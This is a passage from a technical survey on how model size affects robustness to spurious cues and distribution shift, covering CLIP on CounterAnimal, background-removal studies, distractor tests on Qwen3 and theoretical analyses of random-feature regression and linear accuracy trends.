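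Li and colleagues think the discriminative objective makes a model stop learning too early. They measured each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly it pushes the parameters to change. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples soon fell almost to zero, presumably because the spurious cue already gave confident, correct answers. After that, the model could learn little about the real feature from these examples. In the generative model, the gradients didn't fade. If this explanation is right, extra parameters alone wouldn't help a discriminative classifier, because the gradients from majority examples would still fade early.

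Size had a different effect on the generative classifiers. Larger ones did significantly better on FMoW and CivilComments, on both familiar and shifted data. On Camelyon17, however, a small model did much better on slides from the new hospital than a model 5.5 times as large. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger model overfit.

### Counterexamples in language data

In MultiNLI, the misleading cue is a negation word such as "no", "never" or "nothing". Crowd workers asked to contradict a sentence often just negated it, so a negation word in the second sentence of a pair makes the label "contradiction" much more likely. A model that relies on this cue mislabels the pair "The shop is shut" and "The shop is not open", because the second sentence follows from the first.

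Such pairs are counterexamples to the cue, and a training set usually contains some. If it contained none, training would never penalize a model for relying on negation, and adding capacity would not change that. Each counterexample increases the penalty slightly, and in Sagawa's proof the penalty grows in proportion to the number of minority examples.

Pham and colleagues list the number of training examples in each dataset's worst group and the accuracies from ordinary training. The errors here are 100% minus those accuracies.

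| Dataset | Worst group | Examples in that group | Share of training set | Worst-group error with ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60.5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 41.6% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment with negation | 1,483 | 0.7% | 32.5% |

Worst-group error is lower in the datasets with more counterexamples, even though counterexamples make up a smaller share of the training set. This suggests that the absolute number of counterexamples may matter as well as their proportion, but three datasets with different tasks and models can't establish a rule.

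The same few counterexamples can affect models differently. A network trained from scratch may have no general way to connect "not open" with "shut", and so can only memorize the pair as an exception. A pretrained language model may already represent the two phrases similarly, in which case the pair can strengthen a rule that works for other sentences. This would explain why, on MultiNLI, larger BERT models had lower worst-group error only if they were pretrained.

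Earlier work by Tu and colleagues supports part of this explanation. According to Pham and colleagues' summary, it found that pretrained language models are more robust to spurious correlations, but that the size of the gain depends on the number of counterexamples in the training data. If so, pretraining and model size would help a model make better use of counterexamples, but the model would still need them.

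Pham and colleagues also cite a case in which a large pretrained model relied heavily on cues. On a test of argument comprehension, BERT-Large still performed well after researchers hid parts of the input that were logically necessary for the answer. Its high score on the full test is therefore not evidence that it followed the arguments.

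## Misleading cues in large pretrained models

The images in Waterbirds are birds pasted onto backgrounds, so researchers know in advance that the background is the misleading cue. They don't have that knowledge for a model like CLIP, which picks up spurious features from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images whose backgrounds no one has labeled. Without such labels, researchers can't reweight the rare groups during training or even identify them. OpenAI also hasn't released CLIP's training images.

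The standard shifted tests don't fill this gap, because their designers had ImageNet models in mind. A cue that misleads an ImageNet model may not mislead a model trained on web pictures, and vice versa. CLIP's training data may also include pictures much like those in the tests.

### Sorting animals by background

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal to find cues that mislead CLIP itself. They proceeded in four steps:

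1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, using animal names from ImageNet's classes.
2. They removed photographs that were mislabeled, damaged or ambiguous, or in which the animal was small or mostly hidden.
3. They labeled the background of each remaining photograph by hand, as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

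The last step used a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned pictures. The model had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. The finished test covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

For example, the model recognized 97.62% of polar bears (which ImageNet calls "ice bears") on snow but only 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees.

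Because accuracy determined the groups, an easy background isn't necessarily a common one. Wang and colleagues checked how common each background was using Have I Been Trained, a tool for searching training pictures. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list, though many of the counts are tiny. For example, they found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. Arctic foxes were an exception, with 23 pictures showing snow, the easy background, and 26 showing grass.

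### Larger models and more data

Wang and colleagues then tested other CLIP models. They first varied the network while keeping LAION-400M as the pretraining data, then varied the pretraining data while keeping ViT-B/32 as the network. LAION-2B is a larger dataset of about two billion pictures. Accuracy is averaged over the 45 animals.

| Network | Pretraining data | Common background | Uncommon background | Gap (points) |
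|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's data | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.94% | 48.74% | 24.20 |

Wang and colleagues used the model in the top row to choose the groups, which exaggerates that model's gap. If it happened to do badly on a few photographs of foxes on roads, roads were more likely to become the hard background for foxes. Another model wouldn't make all the same mistakes, so its gap would be smaller even if it relied on backgrounds just as much. The apparent benefit of a larger network or more data may therefore be partly due to how the groups were chosen. The choice of groups also depended on the wording of the prompt, "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. When Wang and colleagues averaged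 over 80 different prompts, the top-row model's gap fell from 30.18 to 23.46 points.

The network comparison also mixes the effect of model size with that of patch size. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of parameters and differ mainly in that ViT-B/16 cuts the image into smaller patches, yet switching from the first to the second accounts for 9.2 of the 12.6 points by which the gap narrows. Only the step from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 increases model size substantially, and it also makes the patches slightly smaller.

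Wang and colleagues therefore left out both ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M when they studied scale. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap shrank from 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.61 for ViT-bigG/14, which has roughly 17 times as many parameters. They conclude that larger models are more robust to spurious features and that more data alone doesn't yield the same improvement.

The second conclusion is well supported for ViT-B/16. Training it on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points on common backgrounds and 1.0 on uncommon ones. Data quality mattered much more. A ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B, a filtered collection of about two billion images, scored 85.0% on common backgrounds and 70.6% on uncommon ones. The ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B scored 82.2% and 66.3%, despite having about three times as many parameters.

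### Above the trend or along it

The gap in percentage points usually shrinks as accuracy rises, so it can't show whether larger models rely less on backgrounds. The gap on the logit scale is a better measure because it stays constant along a trend with slope 1.

This table shows that calculation for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, which Wang and colleagues tested with five pretraining datasets. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are both filtered datasets.

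| Pretraining data | B/16 gap (points) | L/14 gap (points) | B/16 gap (logits) | L/14 gap (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.9 | 17.6 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.0 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's data | 16.5 | 15.1 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| DataComp-1B | 16.1 | 9.4 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| DFN-2B | 14.4 | 10.2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The larger model always has a smaller gap between its accuracy in usual and unusual places when the gap is measured in percentage points. Measured in logits, the gap hardly changes with three of the datasets, narrows with DataComp-1B and widens with OpenAI's data. The larger models are clearly more accurate on animals in unusual places, but their accuracy in usual places would predict most of that advantage.

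There is a little more evidence for an effect of size among the largest models. These all learned from LAION-2B:

| Network | Common background | Uncommon background | Gap (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 0.88 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 0.86 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 0.79 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 0.87 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 0.75 |

ViT-bigG/14 scored 77.0% on uncommon backgrounds, 2.4 points above the 74.6% predicted by a trend line with slope 1 through ViT-B/16. But ViT-G/14, the next largest model, has no such advantage, and the advantage of ViT-bigG/14 falls to 0.6 points when every photograph counts equally instead of every animal.

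The slope is uncertain too. A line with a slope of about 1.14 would pass through both ViT-B/16 and ViT-bigG/14, leaving no effective robustness to explain. Wang and colleagues report higher effective robustness in larger models, measured against a fitted trend, but the differences are so small that a different baseline could easily change the result. As with OpenAI's own CLIP models, a steep line through models of different sizes could also hide a benefit of size.

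Two versions of ViT-G/14 offer a useful check because they have the same number of parameters, but one trained on about 12 billion pictures, counting repeats, and the other on about 34 billion. Longer training narrowed the accuracy gap from 15.3 to 13.5 points, but the gap in logits barely moved, from 0.86 to 0.87. For this model, longer training raised accuracy on both groups without changing the relation between them, much as an increase in size usually does.

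### ImageNet models and chatbots that see

Models trained on ImageNet generally did better on CounterAnimal than CLIP models with similar networks. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 scored 85.0% on common backgrounds and 75.0% on uncommon ones, compared with 73.2% and 53.2% for the same network trained on LAION-2B. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP has learned cues that ImageNet models have not.

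The selection of photographs probably explains some of the difference. ImageNet-A puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage because it consists of ResNet-50's mistakes, and CounterAnimal may do the same to CLIP. An ImageNet ResNet-50 scored 81.4% on common backgrounds and 66.1% on uncommon ones, nearly the same as the LAION-2B ViT-L/14, so some ImageNet models have no advantage over CLIP models that are equally accurate on common backgrounds. Size didn't reliably help the ImageNet models either, since ViT-L/16 was less accurate than ViT-B/16 on both groups.

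MiniGPT4 and LLaVA answer questions about pictures by connecting a CLIP-type image encoder to a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Their gaps were only 8.3 and 10.0 points, but this was on an easier version of the test, with 20 possible answers for each animal. Both models are also well above the CLIP trend. MiniGPT4 scored 39.7% on uncommon backgrounds, compared with the roughly 27% predicted by a slope-1 trend through the LAION-2B models.

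MiniGPT4's effective robustness isn't a good reason to prefer it, because it recognized only 48.0% of the animals on common backgrounds. On the same version of the test, a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B recognized 83.8% on common backgrounds and 67.7% on uncommon ones. Changing the background makes less difference when a model already makes many mistakes that have nothing to do with the background.

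### Backgrounds or harder photographs?

All these comparisons assume that the background causes the gap. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by removing the background. If a polar bear on grass is hard to recognize only because of the grass, it should be as easy to recognize as a polar bear on snow once both are cut out of their backgrounds.

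Two tests, both with a ViT-L/14 network, used a separate network to outline the objects in each photograph. The first test replaced everything except the animal with plain gray and enlarged the animal to fill the picture. The second used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline as an extra input. AlphaCLIP still receives the background, but the outline directs its focus to the animal.

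| Method | Gap with full photograph | Gap with outline applied |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, gray background and crop | 15.0 points | 8.5 points |
| AlphaCLIP, outline as extra input | 17.0 points | 15.2 points |

More than half of CLIP's gap remained after the background was removed. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the photographs in the hard group are probably about 8 to 10 points harder for other reasons. For example, flamingos appear in water in the easy group and against the sky in the hard group, so the birds in the hard group are presumably in flight, which could make them harder to recognize.

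The gray-background test is more informative than the AlphaCLIP test, because AlphaCLIP can still use the background. It suggests that the background accounts for at most 6.5 of the 15.0 points. The figure may be lower, since cropping also makes the animal larger, and small animals are harder to recognize. It could be higher if the outlines were worse in the hard group, where an animal in a tree might be difficult to separate from the branches.

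When a photograph contained several outlined objects, their method also used the correct label to choose among them, picking the object to which the classifier gave the highest probability of being that animal. Without using the label, the gap was still 8.8 points for CLIP, so this choice hardly affects the objection.

If harder photographs cause much of the gap, the effect of size on CounterAnimal is hard to interpret. A larger model might narrow the gap by recognizing flying birds better, without relying any less on backgrounds. Repeating the gray-background test on CLIP models of several sizes would help separate these explanations, but Rubinstein and colleagues ran it on only one size.

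### Where the evidence for a wrong answer lies

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, study which part of a picture led CLIP to its answer. Their method groups similar patches of the picture, prevents the model from using each group in turn, and measures how far the match between picture and caption falls. A large fall means the group was important. They then compare the important regions with outlines of the object and its background, and count an error as background-driven if the model gave the wrong answer mainly because of the background.

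On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard photographs were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore occurred on about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. By this measure, the background directly accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups.

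That is much less than the 6.5 points in Rubinstein's experiment. The difference may come from how the two groups define the influence of a background. Suppose a model gives "jaguar" and "cheetah" nearly equal scores, based mostly on a jaguar's coat, and grass in the background raises "cheetah" above "jaguar". Removing the grass would correct the answer. But the coat supplied most of the evidence, so Agarwal and colleagues would probably classify the error as a confusion between similar animals. In their analysis, such confusions made up 60.4% of the errors on CounterAnimal.

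Their own test, COVAR, changes the background while trying to keep the object the same. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then made further versions by changing the object's size, the viewpoint and other features. Editing the pictures makes the comparison more controlled, but the results aren't a natural distribution shift, and an editing error could itself confuse a classifier.

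They tested 18 CLIP-style models. This table gives the results for families with the same pretraining data and nearly the same patch size. The last column is the share of errors driven by the background multiplied by the overall error rate.

| Pretraining data | Network | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
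| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| OpenAI's data | ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| OpenAI's data | ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-B/16 | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-L/14 | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |

ViT-bigG/14 has about six times as many parameters as ViT-L/14, but background-driven errors were equally common in both. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that larger models still rely on backgrounds and that scaling alone won't solve the problem.

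With OpenAI's data, the share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 17.1% as the network grew. The larger network made no more background-driven errors than the smaller one, but it made fewer errors of other kinds, so the background-driven ones made up a larger share of its errors.

The results were different when the objects were made smaller. Across the three LAION-2B networks, background-driven errors fell only modestly, from 24.8% of all pictures for the smallest network to 23.3% for the next and 21.7% for the largest. A small object presumably gives the model less information, so it relies more on the background.

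### Ranking true pictures above false ones

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about size. They found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real members of a class from pictures that contain only a misleading cue.

To find such pictures, they broke down CLIP's internal representation into thousands of components, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of picture. They then looked for components that made an unusually large contribution to a high score for the wrong class, and inspected them by hand. This yielded more than 220 failures of four kinds:

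- Some class names have several meanings. "Crane" can be a bird or a machine.
- Some names contain another name, such as "Egyptian cat".
- Some pictures contain misleading text.
- Some pictures contain an object or setting that often accompanies the class. An empty bird feeder scoring highly for "hummingbird" would be an example.

Only the last kind is a spurious feature in the usual sense, and 57 of the cases came from it. Dreyer and colleagues added 50 more from earlier research on ImageNet.

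They measured performance by *AUROC*, which has a simple interpretation:

AUROC = P( score of a true picture > score of a distractor ).

The two pictures are chosen at random, and ties count as half. A model that can't tell them apart has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always scores the true picture higher has an AUROC of 1. In the invented hummingbird example, a model could give the empty feeder a fairly high score and still have a perfect AUROC, as long as every real hummingbird scored higher.

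The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Dreyer and colleagues test whether a model ranks true pictures above a set of known distractors, while Agarwal and colleagues examine why a model got certain pictures wrong. A larger model can improve at the ranking while a similar proportion of its remaining mistakes comes from the background. The studies also use different pictures, because COVAR places a real object in an unusual setting, while a distractor lacks the object.

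The evidence in Dreyer's study that size helps has some weaknesses. The researchers found the distractors by examining a ViT-B/16, so the set is biased toward that model's mistakes, much as CounterAnimal is biased toward the mistakes of a ViT-B/32. Their largest model, ViT-H/14, was also pretrained on different data from the others. The best comparison is between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, both pretrained on DataComp, but the choice of distractors would also affect that comparison most.

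Larger models were also better at separating true pictures from ordinary pictures of unrelated classes, so some of their advantage on distractors must come from better recognition in general. Because Dreyer and colleagues didn't compare large and small models with equal scores on ordinary pictures, their results don't show effective robustness.

Retraining only the last step of a model can change how much it relies on a cue without changing its size. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of a CLIP model for skin images to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer. The classifier learned to associate a red tint with harmless marks. When the researchers made the images redder, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. They then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the part of the representation that corresponds to redness, and left the CLIP model unchanged.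 This reduced the drop from about 21 points to 5.

### Shortcuts in prompts

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) prompted language models with a few solved examples in which a cue, such as a particular word, appeared with one label. They then tested the models on inputs that contained the cue but had a different correct label. Larger models were more likely to follow the cue.

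The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, asked whether a person had been right to take a bet, judging by its expected value. A bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50 has an expected value of $85, so taking it is sensible even if the person then loses. In the solved examples, the good bets had all won and the bad ones had all lost, so a model could answer every example correctly by looking only at the outcome. In the test questions, good bets had lost and bad ones had won, and larger models did worse.

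Wei, Kim and colleagues found in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) that on six of the contest's eleven tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again in PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

They also differ from reliance on a background learned in pretraining. The solved examples in the Hindsight Neglect prompts fit two rules equally well, and a model that picks up patterns quickly will be more likely to pick up the wrong one. An even better model may work out which rule is intended. That would explain why performance falls and then rises as models grow, but it gives little evidence of whether larger models depend more or less on cues in their training data.

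### Irrelevant text and Qwen3

More recent tests add distracting text instead of misleading examples. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took questions from 11 existing tests of document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. To each question they added a random document, a random conversation, or a "hard negative", which is a passage that another language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

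Two of the models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, come from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. This table gives the ordinary average of their scores on the 11 tests.

| Added text | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 63.5 |
| Random document | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| Random conversation | 51.4 | 53.8 |
| Hard negative | 40.3 | 40.5 |

The two models score almost the same on the original questions, so their losses can be compared directly. The larger model lost 4.6 points less than the smaller one when the added text was random documents, and 1.6 points less when it was random conversations. With hard negatives, both models lost about 23 points. So the larger model was better at ignoring plainly irrelevant text, but not text that looked relevant.

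Even the advantage on random documents depends heavily on a few tests. About half of it comes from BBQ, a test of social bias, on which the smaller model fell from 82 to 54 and the larger one only from 94 to 90. On AIME25, a set of competition math problems, the larger model lost fewer points but started at 56.0, compared with 82.7 for the smaller model.

Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores much more weight than the ordinary average does. By that measure, hard negatives cut the smaller model's score by 43.9% and the larger model's by 40.5%, a small advantage for the larger model that the ordinary average doesn't show. The harmonic mean of an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek fell by 80.6%, while its ordinary average fell by about 45%. The difference comes largely from one tool-use test on which the model scored below 1%.

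The size difference between the two Qwen3 models is also less clear than their names suggest. The larger model can store more in its 30 billion parameters, but it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token (the "A3B" in its name). This is fewer than the smaller model uses, so the larger model doesn't do more computation per token.

Inserted distractors are not a natural distribution shift, because the researchers chose the extra text and added it to unchanged questions. The random documents come closest to ordinary use, since a search system often returns unhelpful pages. Hard negatives are closer to a deliberate attempt to mislead.

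## What theory predicts about size under shift

Experiments can show what happens as models grow, but often not why, so theorists have studied models simple enough to analyze mathematically. The simplest is linear regression, where a little algebra shows what extra size could and couldn't do.

Suppose the correct answer for an input x is w · x, a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and that training produces the weights ŵ. The estimation error is e = ŵ − w, so the prediction for x is off by e · x. Averaging the square of this over the test inputs gives

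test error = average of (e · x)² = eᵀSe,

where S, the second-moment matrix, is the average of xxᵀ over the test inputs. With two uncorrelated inputs x₁ and x₂ that average zero, this becomes

test error = s₁e₁² + s₂e₂²,

where s₁ and s₂ are the variances of the two inputs.

The vector e depends on the model and S depends on the test set, so the same model has a different error on each test set. In this invented example, x₁ has a variance of 1 on both test sets, while x₂ has a variance of 0.01 on the ID test set and 1 on the OOD test set.

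| Model | e | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The models have the same error on familiar data, but under shift A's error is a hundred times B's. If a change halves both components of e, the model's errors on familiar and shifted data both fall to a quarter, and the model moves along a straight line through the origin. In linear regression, a larger model can therefore leave the trend only if the extra size changes the direction of e as well as its length.

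### An input that never varies in training

Now suppose that the true weights are (1, 1) but x₂ is zero in every training example. For instance, the model might predict a sensor reading, with x₂ as the departure from room temperature and all the training data from an air-conditioned laboratory. Any weights (1, c) fit the training data perfectly, because c always multiplies zero. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the *minimum-norm* solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is (1, 0).

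Outdoors, x₂ has a variance of 0.25. The estimation error is e = (0, −1), so the OOD error is 0.25 · (−1)² = 0.25, while the ID error is zero. A million more laboratory readings would not change either number, because they contain no information about the effect of temperature.

Extra capacity can't supply that information either. Give the model m features, each a random mixture aᵢx₁ + bᵢx₂ with standard normal coefficients, and let it take the minimum-norm weights on those features that fit the training data. Its overall weight on x₂ is then (a · b)/(a · a), which depends only on the luck of the draw. This weight averages zero and has a variance of 1/(m − 2) when m is above 2, so the average OOD error is

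0.25 · (1 + 1/(m − 2)).

The average OOD error is 0.5 with 3 features, 0.275 with 12 and 0.2525 with 102, while the ID error is always zero. Larger models are more robust here at equal ID error, but only because they put less accidental weight on x₂. Their average OOD error never falls below 0.25, the error of a model that ignores temperature.

Varied data can remove the remaining error. If the labels are exact, a single reading at another temperature determines the missing weight. If the labels have noise of variance 1, k readings with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = ±0.5 leave an average error of 1/k from x₂. Four readings therefore give an error of 0.25, the same as ignoring temperature, while a hundred reduce it to 0.01. Pretraining can also help, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues argued. If the model starts with a weight of 0.9 on x₂, the laboratory data won't change it, and the OOD error is 0.0025.

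This example only illustrates the idea and does not prove anything about deep networks. A network's design can sometimes make up for missing data. For instance, moving the object in a picture typically lowers the accuracy of a fully connected network but has little effect on a convolutional one.

### Random features and the straight line

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) analyzes a richer model, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts only the output layer, so the network performs linear regression on m random, nonlinear features of the input. Increasing m makes the network larger.

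They make these main assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, with one covariance matrix in training and another at test.
- The same linear rule connects inputs to labels in both cases, with added noise in the training labels. A shift of this kind, which changes the inputs but not the rule, is called *covariate shift*.
- The number of inputs p, training examples n and features m all grow toward infinity in fixed proportions.
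- Every direction of the input varies at least a little in training. This excludes the sensor example, where x₂ never varied.

Even a little variation helps, but the model may need many examples to benefit. For ordinary linear regression with n above p + 1, Tripuraneni and colleagues give the expected error as

error = σ² / (n − p − 1) · Σ (rᵢ / λᵢ),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, λᵢ is the variance of the training inputs in direction i, and rᵢ is the variance of the test inputs in the same direction. Suppose there are two inputs, 103 examples and σ² = 1. With no shift, both ratios are 1 and the error is 0.02. If one input varies a hundred times as much at test as in training, its ratio becomes 100 and the error rises to 1.01. A shift is "hard", in their terms, if the test inputs vary relatively more in the directions that varied least in training.

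For the random-feature network, the effect of width becomes simple once there are more features than examples. With no penalty on large weights, their formulas reduce to

error = A + B · n/(m − n).

The constants A and B depend on the training set and the test distribution but not on m. When m is only slightly above n, the network has barely enough features to fit every example. It needs large weights to fit them, and these amplify noise and chance properties of the random features. With more features it can fit the same examples with smaller weights, and the error falls toward A, which more width can't reduce.

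This table uses invented constants, A = 0.10 and B = 0.05 for the ID test, and A = 0.25 and B = 0.10 for the OOD test.

| Features per example (m/n) | ID error | OOD error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.200 |
| 11 | 0.105 | 0.260 | 0.155 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.150 |

The gap between OOD and ID error shrinks as the network grows. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that this gap never widens with network size for hard shifts that keep the overall scale of the inputs the same, and they describe this as greater robustness. But in the table, OOD error always equals 0.05 plus twice the ID error, so all the networks lie on one straight line and would have no effective robustness by the standard of Taori and colleagues.

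The two errors are linearly related because width enters both only through n/(m − n). Eliminating that term gives a line whose slope is the ratio of the two B's. At equal scale, the theory predicts a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues find the same pattern among published ImageNet classifiers, with a slope above 1 for grayscale images and below 1 for images on which human annotators agreed strongly.

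The theory explains only part of the empirical trend, though. Its line connects networks of different widths trained on the same number of examples, and changing that number can change A, B and the line. But Miller and colleagues found that models trained on different amounts of CIFAR-10 stay on one line. The relation is also far from linear when m is smaller than n, and many real shifts are neither wholly hard nor wholly easy.

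Regularization can also change how size affects OOD error. In one set of calculations, when the penalty on large weights was chosen to minimize ID error, OOD error rose with width over part of the range if the shift was hard enough. Choosing the penalty to minimize OOD error removed the rise. In practice, people often lack the labeled OOD data needed to make that choice.

The results depend most on the labeling rule staying the same. A misleading cue can break this assumption. In the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, the cue usually matched the label in training but never did in the worst group, so the probability of a label given the same input differed between training and test. A simulation in which larger models do worse when a cue stops working therefore doesn't contradict a theorem that they do better under covariate shift.

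### Shifts that expose fitted noise

Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study a similar random-feature network but focus on *benign overfitting*. In benign overfitting, a model fits every training label, including the noise, yet surprisingly still predicts new ID examples almost as well as possible.

Overfitting can be harmless because each training example has many minor features that hardly overlap with those of other examples. The network can use these features to fit the noise in one example's label without much affecting its predictions on other inputs. A shift changes the inputs so that the fitted noise affects predictions more. Adding random features reduces this effect by keeping the minor features of different examples more separate.

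Hao and colleagues represent a shift by adding a random displacement δ to each test input, with the label following the same rule for the displaced input. They prove that ID error approaches the best achievable level as the training set grows, while OOD error stays above its best level by at least

C · σ² · τ · (p/m + q).

Here C is a constant, τ is the strength of the shift, and q is the share of the input's total variance in low-variance directions. The bound holds only if the network has at least as many features as inputs. Increasing m from p to 10p reduces p/m from 1 to 0.1 but leaves q unchanged. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, q is close to 1, so even unlimited width would lower the bound by only about half.

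The upper bound also contains p/m, plus terms that don't depend on width. The true error could lie anywhere between the two bounds, so they don't prove that a wider network always does better, but simulations support the claim. With 40 inputs and 40 training examples, averaged over 500 runs, adding features lowered OOD error. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks also lowered it, but the benefit shrank as the networks grew wider.

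The key assumption is that the displacement δ is unrelated to the original input and to the label noise. Hao and colleagues give the example of predicting men's weight from their height in one country and testing in another where men are taller. They simplify this in their proofs by assuming that δ averages zero, so the shift spreads heights out without raising their average.

An attacker breaks the assumption that δ is independent of the input by choosing δ separately for each input to exploit the noise the model has fitted. Hao and Zhang had earlier found that more parameters make benignly overfitted models more vulnerable to such attacks. Some natural shifts could also break this independence. If a test set puts waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the change of background depends on the bird in the picture.

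Hao and colleagues find that the variances of image features in DomainNet differ greatly between photographs and drawings. This finding supports their decision to allow large shifts but doesn't test whether the displacement is independent of the input.

The theorem's conditions are also far from ordinary practice, since p must be at least n⁴. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the training set could have at most 19 pictures. The simulations show the effect without meeting this condition, which suggests that the effect doesn't require it, but they don't show that the effect occurs in a large trained network.

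### Why accuracies form a line

These theories concern squared error in networks that learn only their final layer. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) instead starts from the mistakes that classifiers share and assumes nothing about how the classifiers work.

Suppose a small, a medium and a large classifier have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every picture the smaller ones do. This divides the pictures into four groups, and a shift changes how common each group is. The mild shift in this table is invented, and the uneven one is an example from Mania and Sra.

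| Which classifiers are right | ID test | Mild shift | Uneven shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Medium and large | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| Large only | 10% | 11% | 0% |
| None | 20% | 27% | 10% |

After the mild shift, the small, medium and large classifiers have accuracies of 50%, 62% and 73%. A line from the small classifier to the large one would predict 61.5% for the medium one, half a point below its actual accuracy. After the uneven shift, the accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, and the medium classifier is 20 points above the line. The three would lie exactly on a line if the two middle groups grew or shrank by the same factor.

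A line therefore requires a shift that doesn't change these groups too unevenly and classifiers that make similar mistakes. Mania and Sra construct three classifiers that have the same ID accuracies and make their mistakes independently. A shift within the limits they measured for ImageNet-V2 changes the accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, leaving the second classifier 16.3 points below the line through the other two. If each classifier had also been correct wherever the less accurate ones were, Mania and Sra's theorem would limit this distance to 5.5 points.

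They checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet classifiers. In every pair, the less accurate classifier was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of the pictures. In 76% of pairs, this happened on fewer than 5%. To measure the shift, they took three classifiers at a time and compared how common each pattern of right and wrong answers was on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Each pattern's share on ImageNet-V2 was between about 69% and 138% of its share on ImageNet, with a small extra allowance for rare patterns.

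With the 5% figure, these limits guarantee that three classifiers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% lie within 4.2 points of some line. The real classifiers are all within 1 point of the trend on the probit scale. The conditions therefore explain why there should be a trend, but not fully why it is so tight.

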